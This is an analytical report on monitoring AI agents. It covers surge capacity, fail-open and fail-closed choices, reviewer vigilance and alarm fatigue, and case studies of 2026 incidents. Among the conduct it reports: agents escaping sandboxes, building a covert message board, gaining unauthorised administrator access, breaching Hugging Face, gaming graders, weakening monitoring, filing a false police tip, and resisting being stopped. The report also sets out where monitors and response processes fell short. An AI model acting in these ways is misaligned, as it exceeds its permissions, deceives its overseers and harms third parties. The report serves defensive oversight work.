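Restricting one model can push work onto others. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after OpenAI required more secure environments for its Astra models in August 2026, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class models fell 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose 17.2%. If Astra-class models had been using less than about 23% of the processors, the total in use would have gone up. A developer who slows one kind of agent should check that the monitors for the others can handle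 the displaced work.

### Failing open or closed

If the monitor stops working, the agents can carry on without it (fail open) or stop until it returns (fail closed). At the running example's routine rate, about 4,200 sessions start in an hour, and 0.8 of them contain a problem on average. For an hour's outage, the developer has to decide whether leaving about one problem session unmonitored is worse than delaying about 4,200 sessions. One problem could easily be worse at a bank or in a cybersecurity evaluation, but the delay is probably worse if the agents only summarise documents.

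A developer can let agents continue some actions while the monitor is down and make them wait for others. For example, an agent could keep reading files and drafting code but wait before it sends data outside the company, deletes anything or starts other agents. Another option is to let agents work normally for ten minutes and then pause them. This prevents a brief fault from interrupting everyone, though an agent can do a lot of damage in ten minutes. In either case, the system should save the unmonitored activity and send it for review when the monitor returns.

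A fail-closed rule works only if something enforces it. Help Net Security reports two runs at OpenAI that continued with weakened monitoring because no automatic mechanism stopped them. Programs that an agent has started may also keep running after the agent is stopped. In METR's data, a background program posted a message about 3.5 hours after the last entry in its agent's transcript, although the transcript may have been incomplete.

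Failing closed can be expensive and delay work. After the July incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. Many Astra workloads were still paused in mid-August, and OpenAI said the cost and delay to its research were great.

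Restarting after a stop can cause another surge. If the monitor can review 5,000 sessions an hour and 4,200 normally arrive, a one-hour stop leaves 4,200 sessions waiting. With spare capacity for only 800 an hour, the monitor needs about five hours to clear them. The developer should release the waiting sessions gradually, since releasing them all at once could overload the monitor again.

OpenAI similarly expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity when a highest-priority alert pages them, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. During a surge, this rule stops more harmless work. If a team can check four alerts an hour and one arrives each hour, about 22% take longer than 30 minutes under the simple queueing model. If two arrive each hour, the share rises to 37%. The rule protects against slow reviews, but teams that face many needless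 pauses may be tempted to clear alerts too quickly.

### When monitor and agent share a service

A monitor often uses the same model provider, account or computing cluster as the agents, so a surge in the agents' use can take away the capacity the monitor needs. Suppose they share a quota of 100 million tokens a minute, of which the agents normally use 60 million and the monitor 12 million. If the agents' demand triples and their requests are served first, nothing is left for the monitor.

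Reserving a sixth of the quota for the monitor means that a shortage slows the agents instead of leaving them unmonitored. The agents are then capped at about 83 million tokens a minute, and the monitor can keep up with that rate if it needs 20% as much computing as they do.

Switching to a backup model doesn't help if it runs on the same failing service. The engineering blog Tech Trenches describes an incident on 25 October 2026 that affected five Claude models for half an hour, so a system that fell back from Opus to Sonnet to Haiku would have hit the same errors each time. Using models from different companies is safer, but they can still fail at the same time, as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did on 3 September. Using a second host for the same model can also help. Anthropic described three faults in September 2025, two of which did not affect the copies that Amazon runs on its cloud service.

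Error messages can also be misleading. On 2 June, a broken rate limiter at OpenAI rejected valid Codex requests for about 50 minutes as if users had exceeded their quotas. A monitor programmed to wait and try again after such a message would have waited the whole time. But retrying too often adds load. If every rejected request is sent three more times, a service already under strain gets up to four times the traffic. A sensible compromise is to wait longer after each failure and switch to another host if rejections continue even though the monitor is within its quota.

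Some faults produce no error. In one of the September 2025 faults, Anthropic's system sent some requests to the wrong servers, and users got worse answers that looked normal. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of requests to one model. A monitor with this fault would still return a verdict on every session, so checks for missing verdicts would not detect it, but planted test cases might.

Each backup also needs its own threshold, chosen in advance on the same labelled sessions. A score of 7 may mean different things from different models, and a developer who switches during a surge has no time to find out. The backup may have to serve for weeks. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all users after a US government directive, and the model took 19 days to return to GitHub's coding assistant.

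### Rehearsing a surge

Developers can test these arrangements by replaying recorded traffic through a copy of the system at three times its normal speed. The recording should include planted problem sessions and some unfamiliar work, because a test with only familiar sessions would produce too few flags. Developers then measure coverage, detection and the time each alert takes to reach a person. They can repeat the test with the main model switched off to see whether the backup can handle the traffic.

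The rehearsal also helps the team decide when to take each measure. One useful signal is the expected wait, the number of cases in the queue divided by the number staff complete per day. In the running example, the wait reaches nearly two days at the end of the first day of the surge, well before the backlog becomes unmanageable. The team could agree to read the highest-priority cases first once the wait exceeds an hour, and to limit new sessions once it exceeds half a day. It should also agree in advance who may stop the agents, so that nobody has to seek permission during the surge.

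## Human reviewers when alerts are rare and when they pile up

Unless a system can stop an agent by itself, an alert prevents harm only if a person reads it, recognises the problem and acts. In the running example, the monitor and the investigator together catch 85.5% of problem sessions. That figure drops to 77% if the people who read the alerts wrongly dismiss one real case in ten, and to 60% if they dismiss three in ten, a loss that tests of the monitor alone don't measure.

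Reviewers who rarely see real problems stop expecting them and give up looking too soon. When alerts pile up, reviewers respond more slowly or ignore some of them.

### Quiet periods

The oldest evidence comes from the Second World War, when radar operators seemed to miss more signals the longer they watched. Mackworth (1948), in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, had people watch a pointer on a blank clock face for two hours. It moved one step each second, but 12 times every half hour it jumped two steps, which the observers had to report. They showed what psychologists call vigilance decline, missing about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, then 26%, 27% and 28% in the next three.

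The double jumps in Mackworth's test lasted only a moment, but a reviewer can read a transcript at their own pace. His result therefore applies better to someone watching a live dashboard than to someone working through a queue.

Rarity makes people more likely to miss a target, even when they can look for as long as they like. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. At the lower rate, they also typically gave up on an empty picture in less time than they needed to find a tool.

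Wolfe and colleagues (2007) repeated the work with X-ray images of luggage in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. People could still tell targets from other objects as well as before, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. Some of this is rational. If a share p of the pictures contain a target, someone who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a target only when:

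probability of this evidence with a target / probability without one > (1 − p) / p

The table compares this rule with the 2005 results, using two bell curves whose averages are three standard deviations apart.

| Pictures with a target | Ratio required | Misses under the rule | Misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 9 | 22% | 16% |
| 1% | 99 | 51% | 30% |

The volunteers' behaviour moved closer to the rule but did not fully match it. The rule is wrong for a monitoring team because it treats a missed break-in as no worse than 20 wasted minutes. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to persuade people to accept weaker evidence, and most failed.

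People may miss more targets when targets are rare partly because they press keys hastily. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that the misses persisted in harder searches, which are more like transcript review. Letting reviewers reopen a dismissed case takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if haste causes few of their misses.

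The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, 2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's normal workload over nine months, so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When some of them read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Like transcript reviewers, radiologists judge ambiguous evidence at their own pace, though an image takes far less time to read than a day of agent activity.

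What matters is how common real problems are in the reviewer's own queue, which can be very different from how common they are in the traffic. In the running example:

| What people read | Cases per day | Real problems per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags straight from the monitor | 518 | 18 | 3.5% |
| Alerts after the investigator | 37 | 17 | 46% |
| The same alerts in the surge | 171 | 51 | 30% |
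| Flags from the random audit | 25 | 0.1 at most | 0.4% |

An accurate investigator thus saves reviewers time and protects them from the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers who read the random audit are the most exposed to this effect. If they overlook a third of the real cases, the estimate of the monitor's misses is a third too low, and the monitor appears better than it is.

Most real flags may also be mild. According to Diario TI, Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor on about a million coding-agent tasks and concluded that most flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeager agents, with no hostile intent. A reviewer who has read 50 such flags may well interpret a serious case the same way.

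Overreliance on automation, often called complacency, is a separate problem. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, gave people a flight simulation in which software dealt with most engine faults. The participants had to catch the faults it missed while steering and managing fuel. When the software's reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33% of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes, they caught about 82%. Participants with no other task caught the failures efficiently in both conditions.

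A reviewer who has other duties and receives reports from a reliable investigator is in a similar position. The similarity is strongest when the reviewer is expected to catch what the investigator missed, and weaker when an alert identifies the suspicious action directly.

### Busy periods

Hospitals provide the best measurements of alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms after many that needed no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) recorded 210 hours of video in a children's hospital and reviewed 5,070 alarms from patient monitors. No action was needed for 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward. The more of these alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. However, nurses with many alarms may also have had sicker patients and more to do, which could explain part of the delay.

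In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker and colleagues studied how 112 doctors and other clinicians responded to reminders in patients' electronic records. With each additional reminder during a visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one, and they also accepted fewer when more were repeats. Overall workload had no measurable effect, and responses to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. For AI monitoring, this suggests merging duplicate alerts may help more than reducing the total number.

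The usual evidence from computer security is weaker. Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts face thousands of alerts a day and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, but burnout doesn't measure how many attacks the staff miss. Layman and Roden (2023) measured performance directly in *A controlled experiment on the impact of intrusion detection false alarm rate on analyst performance*. Participants judged simulated security alerts, of which 50% were false for one group and 86% for the other. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and the precision of its verdicts was 47% lower, but it recognised real attacks about as often as the other group.

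The drop in precision does not necessarily mean that the second group judged alerts less well. If both groups confirmed 80% of real alerts and wrongly confirmed 20% of false ones, precision would still be 80% for the first group and 39% for the second, because a larger share of the second group's alerts were false. The extra time is more worrying. If the staff in the running example slowed down as much, they could handle 43 cases a day instead of 60.

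Air traffic control provides the best-known evidence against alarm fatigue. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored real ones or responded more slowly. Often they had redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

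That last detail probably explains much of the difference from hospitals. Controllers watch the aircraft themselves, so they can check an alert at a glance, and it serves as a backup to their own judgement. A nurse in another room has to walk over to check an alarm. The controllers also had fewer false alerts, and even a false one usually concerned aircraft worth watching.

| Setting | Alerts that were false or needed no action | Effect of more such alerts |
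|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | 45% | No delay or missed real alerts found |
| Simulated security alerts | 50% or 86% | Slower work, similar detection |
| Children's intensive care | 87% | Slower response |
| Children's ward | 99% | Slower response |
| Running example, after the investigator | 54% | – |
| Running example, in the surge | 70% | – |
| Running example, without the investigator | 96.5% | – |

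In the running example, alerts that the investigator has screened are false about as often as the controllers' were, while the false alarm rate for unscreened flags is closer to the hospital figures. But transcript reviewers have no independent view of what the agent is doing, which makes them more like nurses than controllers, and they take much longer than nurses to check an alert. Srikumar and Nguyen add that some verdicts require knowledge of the field. If an agent rejects a bank's new client, for instance, the reviewer must decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory. The air traffic result is therefore weak evidence that transcript reviewers would cope with many false alarms.

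### On-call arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic

Diario TI (2026) reports that OpenAI limits when it pages staff because of false alarms. It pages them around the clock only for frontier training, during working hours for most other traffic, and never for internal Codex use. In the running example, about 20 false alarms a day remain even after the investigator has screened the flags. If each one paged somebody, nearly seven would arrive during an eight-hour night.

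The restriction causes long delays, though. With a 40-hour working week, offices are closed 76% of the time, and an alert that arrives at a random time while they are closed waits an average of 20 hours for the next working day to begin. An alert that arrives on a Friday evening waits more than 60 hours. Long-running agents make this worse, since employees can start a task before they go home.

Even where paging works well, the response can be slow. In September 2026, a model in a training run reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been isolated. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, states that the monitor caught it after about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued until about two and a half hours had passed. More than two hours of the delay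 therefore came after the review began, and OpenAI revised its response procedures as a result. A developer who measures only the time until someone opens an alert would miss this delay.

METR found that human review at Anthropic was delayed by days, Diario TI reports. METR's reviewers had limited access, and in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

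Diario TI gives no reason for the backlog, but the structure of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) suggests why the company may tolerate some delay. The report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and besides offline monitoring it describes measures that block actions, such as isolated environments, reviews of code changes and blocking classifiers. A review three days late can still find a bad code change in time to undo it, but a message that an agent has sent to someone outside the company can't be recalled.

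On 18 July, a Claude model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic noticed it on 28 September, 72 days later. An alert may have sat in a queue during that time, or the monitor may never have flagged the session. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to record when the action happened, when the monitor flagged it, when a person opened the alert and when the agent stopped.

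### Remedies and their evidence

A summary of the evidence can save reviewers time, but it can also mislead them. In *Automation bias in mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. A summary should therefore quote and link to the relevant passages and logs, and the investigator's verdict should stay hidden until the reviewer has recorded their own.

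The summary should also separate what an agent did from whether it succeeded. Mediafax reports that after the September incident, OpenAI found that its process had treated some alerts as failed attempts at outside access because the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, even though its requests had reached outside services.

Severity levels let a team answer the most dangerous alerts in minutes and leave the rest for the next day. Nurses in a second video study by Bonafide and colleagues (2017) took a median of 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for others, even though only 0.5% of all alarms needed action. People can evidently stay responsive to one kind of alarm while they ignore many others. But this depends on correct labels, and OpenAI found that its monitor had given some cases similar to September's a different severity than OpenAI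 expected.

Planted cases can train reviewers as well as test the monitor. Airports have long inserted fictional threats into screeners' X-ray images. Of the approaches Wolfe and colleagues tried in the laboratory in 2007, only a short burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. People then kept accepting weaker evidence when targets became rare again. For the random audit in the running example, three planted cases a day would raise the share of cases containing a problem from 0.4% to about 11% and take an hour to read. They would also measure how often reviewers miss a problem. Nobody has shown that this training works for transcripts, and reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases. In a surge, the hour is probably better spent on real alerts.

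The evidence for rotating reviewers is mixed. Mackworth found no decline in performance when observers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, and in the 2017 hospital study, nurses' response times grew by about 15% with each hour of the shift. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested a related idea in a trial of nearly 1.2 million women in English breast screening. Two people read each mammogram, and in half of the batches the second reader worked in the opposite order, so that the two would be tired at different points. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same. Rotation therefore matters most for live watching and long on-call shifts, and less for people who read at their own pace and can take breaks.

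A second reader helps only if the two work separately. Taylor and Potts (2008) pooled studies of breast screening and found that two readers with a procedure for settling disagreements detected somewhat more cancers and recalled fewer healthy women than one reader did. But Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that two-person crews in a flight simulation followed faulty automation about as often as people working alone. Giving the second reader only the cases that the first dismissed saves time. If the first reader wrongly dismisses 10% of the 17 real cases and correctly dismisses all 20 false alarms, the second has about 22 cases to read, which takes seven hours instead of the 12 needed to reread everything. When a queue is already growing, only dismissed cases that could have severe consequences are likely to justify a second reading.

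Of these remedies, only automatic pauses limit harm while nobody is looking. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (in Russian) describes OpenAI's Control Room, which gives every research workload an identifier. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before producing a response, and Control Room denies it if someone has stopped that workload. Generation ends within 35 seconds of the decision to stop, rather than immediately, because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. The monitor can also order the stop itself, which avoids the wait for a person to decide.

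Whether to pause before a person decides depends on how often alerts are real. If p is the chance that an alert is real, a pause is worthwhile when:

p × harm prevented during the wait > (1 − p) × cost of interrupting harmless work

When 46% of alerts are real, pausing is worthwhile if the harm it prevents on a real alert is at least about 1.2 times the harm an interruption causes. The required ratio rises to about 28 for unscreened flags, of which 3.5% are real. Pausing also prevents more harm when the wait for a reviewer is longer, so a developer could reasonably pause more readily at night than during the day.

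When a session with OpenAI's long-running model is paused, the user decides when the agent may continue. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished. OpenAI gives no figures for how often users resumed a session that should have stayed paused. Its planned 30-minute limit for dismissing critical alerts doesn't help if a reviewer dismisses a real one. A developer could guard against this by requiring a written reason for each dismissal and having a second person read the dismissals of critical alerts the same day.

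## What monitors caught and missed in the incidents of 2026

A developer can work out why an incident wasn't stopped by asking whether a monitor covered the activity, whether the monitor flagged it, whether the flag reached people and whether they acted before the damage was done. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about several incidents of 2026 to answer at least some of these questions. In the most serious one, the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the agents continue.

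### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Many agents tried to find the answers instead of solving the tasks. They left each other messages in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied them with software packages, and also used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions.

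No misalignment monitor covered these sessions, because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on uses it considered riskier. But the evaluations were probably much riskier than ordinary use. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that giving models the tools and instructions of its commercial products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. If evaluations made up 5% of a developer's sessions and each was 100 times as likely as any other session to contain a problem, monitoring all the other sessions would cover only 16% of the problem sessions.

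OpenAI did get warnings from its staff and from general security software, which watches networks and accounts rather than agents' transcripts:

| Date | Warning | OpenAI's response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | None described | Agents continued to do both |
| 27 June | A security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it need not stop | Heavy use by agents made Artifactory crash late on 4 July |
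| 5 July | An alert followed the crash | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the known routes; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July | Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff began to stop the runs about five and a half hours later | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July |

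In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) count the late-May observation among several chances OpenAI missed.

People investigated the alert of 27 June, and their findings were largely accurate. They found the message board and saw that agents were using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. They let the run continue, which may have seemed reasonable at the time because scanning a network is normal in a hacking test. But their findings did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response, who were still unaware of the message board and its significance when staff repaired Artifactory on 5 and 6 July. The repair closed the routes OpenAI knew about, and then the same kind of evaluation started again.

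OpenAI's log contains no alert between 5 and 19 July, the period in which Hugging Face was breached. Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Less than 13 hours after they could first run commands on one server, they had administrator access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that the company went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

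On 19 July, an alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that delay, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of one of OpenAI's own servers. Staff took much longer to find every copy of the model. They reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but they later found another version still running at a low level and stopped it on 29 July.

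27 June was a Saturday, and 5 and 19 July were Sundays. OpenAI doesn't mention staffing as a cause, so this may be a coincidence. But agents also run on weekends, when most companies have fewer people available to investigate an alert or overrule a colleague's decision.

### OpenAI's replay

In August, OpenAI claimed that its newly expanded monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It later gave more precise figures from a replay of the recorded activity through its current monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this replay the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

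It is unclear when the replay started. In OpenAI's log, agents reached the internet more than 76 hours before they first obtained Hugging Face's internal data. An alert 30 minutes after they first reached the internet would have given the security team about three days' warning, so OpenAI probably counted from a later escape. Thirty hours before the breach is about 22:40 UTC on 9 July, and the technical report describes an agent breaking out of its sandbox and reaching the internet that night. If the replay started then, agents had already had some internet access for nearly two days. The monitors may have missed that earlier access, or OpenAI may have left it out of the test.

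The replay shows that the transcripts contained enough evidence for a monitor to recognise the problem, and that the current monitor can find it quickly. However, this was a relatively easy case for a monitor that reads the chain of thought. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models wrote very explicitly about their attempts to deceive the automated graders, and none of the known attempts to tamper with the record affected the logs that monitors read.

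One detected incident is also very weak evidence about the detection rate. A single success is compatible with a miss rate as high as 95%, by the formula used earlier for tests without a miss. The hundreds of agents involved do not count as hundreds of separate tests, because they shared messages and copied one another's methods.

The replay also doesn't measure false alarms. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe, but they would presumably also flag many honest attempts, because ExploitGym asks agents to write attacks. To find out whether a monitor can distinguish cheating from the assigned work, OpenAI would have to replay sessions in which agents followed the rules and count how many the monitor flagged.

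A bigger weakness of the replay is that the monitor's designers already knew about the incident. For its reviews of past sessions, OpenAI improved, "with the benefit of hindsight", its ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in July. If the designers used the same knowledge, for example by adding an instruction to look for agents leaving messages in shared services, the monitor would do well on this incident. But the result wouldn't show how it handles behaviour that nobody has thought to describe.

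A fairer test would run the version of the monitor that existed on 20 July, with its instructions and threshold unchanged. METR and Redwood examined the system from about that time, so the comparison may still be possible. OpenAI could also ask people who know nothing about the incident to write new instructions for a reviewer, then test that reviewer on the transcripts.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran Auto-Review on some of the July sessions and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. If OpenAI used a version from before the incident, this result depends less on hindsight than the replay does, and is better evidence of what the technology available at the time could have caught.

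The alert of 27 June had already given OpenAI about 14 days' warning, more than ten times as much as the alert at the end of the replay. An alert based on the chain of thought might have been more persuasive, because it could have shown why an agent was scanning the network. OpenAI has since introduced a 30-minute rule for its highest-priority alerts. Because staff had confirmed on 27 June that the activity was real, the rule would have called for a pause if it had existed then and applied to that alert.

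### Detection in minutes and in months

OpenAI's system did much better in September, when a model in training exploited a network fault to reach the internet. Coverage, detection and escalation all worked, but the response was slow. The system raised a flag within 15 minutes, and a person reviewed it three minutes later. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened their containment.

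This case is better evidence for the monitor than the replay is, because it happened in live use and nobody had chosen it in advance. But unauthorised internet access was central to the July incident, so the problem was familiar by September, and the case provides little evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar one.

Anthropic took far longer to find the false police tip of 18 July, reportedly noticing it 72 days later, on 28 September. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form and falsely indicated that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam and not forwarded to the police. The timeline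 does not say when Anthropic discovered the tip, but it dates the disclosure to 9 October, so the discovery took at most 83 days.

Comparing 15 minutes with 72 days makes OpenAI's monitoring look better than two cases can justify. OpenAI's model crossed a network boundary it was never supposed to cross, and software can check for that. The Claude model was allowed to visit web pages and fill in forms, so a monitor would have had to recognise that this form went to real investigators and that the information was invented. The Claude model was also small and doing routine work, which made it a less obvious candidate for close monitoring, and its session may have been part of the traffic from which Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample.

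A review after the event could not have stopped the model from submitting the form. But if the tip had reached investigators, a review the next day could have let Anthropic withdraw it before they spent time on it.

In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary coding work had weakened its monitoring. According to Help Net Security, neither case triggered an immediate page or an automatic stop.

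### Coverage, detection and response failures

| Case | Coverage | Detection | Reached people | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: misalignment monitors | None | – | – | – |
| Hugging Face: security alert of 27 June | Yes | Yes | Yes, but leaders did not learn about the message board | Run continued |
| Hugging Face: breach of 11–13 July | Security tools only | No alert until 19 July | – | Too late |
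| OpenAI's September case | Yes | Within 15 minutes | Three minutes later | Run continued for over two hours |
| Anthropic's case of 18 July | Unknown | Unknown | Reportedly after 72 days | Too late |

Because of gaps in monitoring, nobody at OpenAI saw the agents' reasoning before the Hugging Face breach. But poor responses contributed to both of OpenAI's cases, and wider monitoring won't fix those responses. Better judgement on 27 June might have prevented the breach even without any misalignment monitors.

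It is harder to establish whether detection also failed. OpenAI later examined the training of the model that did most of the damage and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and that unauthorised communication between agents had become more serious. OpenAI's two accounts from August differ on whether it would have been monitoring such runs. On 18 August, it described frontier training runs as one of the main uses it had monitored before the incident. In its technical report of 26 August, it described internal coding as the main focus of monitoring, in contrast to research workloads.

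If monitors covered those training runs, either they missed the trend or people ignored the flags, and OpenAI would need a better monitor or a better response. If they didn't, this was another gap in coverage, and OpenAI would need to monitor more of its runs. Both accounts could be accurate, since the model was an experimental prototype whose training might not have counted as a frontier run.

People as well as monitors had trouble recognising unfamiliar behaviour. In one case, agents running separate tasks created a shared message board that nobody intended them to have. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require several specialist teams. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the break-in mainly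 as a security problem, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A security team that treats such an incident as an ordinary intrusion will look for the vulnerability and fix it, but the agents will still have a reason to look for another.

There is no public evidence that a backlog of alerts caused any of these failures. In July the volume of agent activity actually helped with detection, because it crashed Artifactory and led staff to discover the administrator access. The difficulty of the work seems to have mattered more. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

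(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A developer can know before an evaluation starts which tasks no model has solved. If it can monitor only a quarter of the sessions, it could start with the ones that involve those tasks. Agents that had more time to reason were also more likely to join the message board, so long sessions should get priority too.

People who decide to intervene can't assume that the agent will cooperate. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic found it very hard to get the model to stop, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. A response plan therefore needs a way to stop the agent from outside the session.

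### Incidents missing from the record

This section covers only incidents that somebody found. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face break-in as the most severe activity of its kind that it has "identified", which leaves open whether it missed anything worse. Incidents that are found may also go unpublished. The reporting scheme in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is voluntary and began in September with six reports about the previous six months. Agent misconduct that leaves no visible damage and triggers no alert probably never enters the public record.

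Outsiders sometimes find incidents that developers have not disclosed. In September, the research organisation Transluce reported that AI agents had apparently tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had recently attributed to the company's agents. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. Nearly four months passed between the first attempt and Transluce's report to the Canadian government.

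Undetected incidents also distort the average time to detection. Suppose monitors caught five of ten incidents within an hour and nobody has found the other five. The average is now less than an hour, but it will rise when somebody discovers one of the others. A developer's average may therefore rise because the developer has become better at searching its records.

When two separate methods search for incidents, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Biologists use the same approach to estimate animal populations:

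estimated total = found by method A × found by method B / found by both

A developer could estimate how many incidents went undetected by comparing the incidents its monitors caught with those reported by outsiders. If monitors caught 12, outsiders reported 6, and 4 were on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 6 / 4, or 18. The lists contain 14 different incidents, so about four remain unknown. The formula assumes that an incident caught by monitors is no more or less likely than any other to be reported by outsiders. In practice, conspicuous incidents are more likely to be on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The public record for 2026 is far too small and selective for a useful calculation.

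Developers can also run newer monitors on old transcripts. OpenAI has done this with millions of past sessions from training and evaluations, which is how it discovered the trends in the July model's training. Developers can only do this if they have kept the transcripts, including those from workloads they did not think worth monitoring at the time.

### Safety cases and outside checks

OpenAI plans to shut down workloads that lack an adequate monitoring safety case, but Help Net Security's account of the plan doesn't specify what evidence a safety case must contain. OpenAI's existing tests of its monitors mostly concern detection.

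The incidents of 2026 suggest further requirements for safety cases. A safety case for ExploitGym would have failed on coverage because no misalignment monitor was running, and the planned rule would have stopped the evaluation. The September training run might well have passed on coverage and detection, and only a timed exercise that ran until the agents had actually stopped would have revealed the slow response. At least one such exercise should take place at a weekend. For detection, results on incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen should count for more than results on a replay of a famous incident. The safety case should also specify who can stop the workload and how the security and alignment teams share information.

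Someone outside the company would then have to check the evidence. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood had enough access inside OpenAI to examine how the system worked and estimate its coverage. But The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier reviews, the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

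The exercise did not cover the expanded system that OpenAI tested in its replay, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of the replay and of the timing of the September response. They also have to rely on OpenAI's account of what staff knew and decided on 27 June, although the company hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings about the incident.

In its public notice of 22 October, METR also repeated, without verifying it, OpenAI's statement that the company had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. Diario TI reports that METR corrected the notice a week later because one fix was still in progress.
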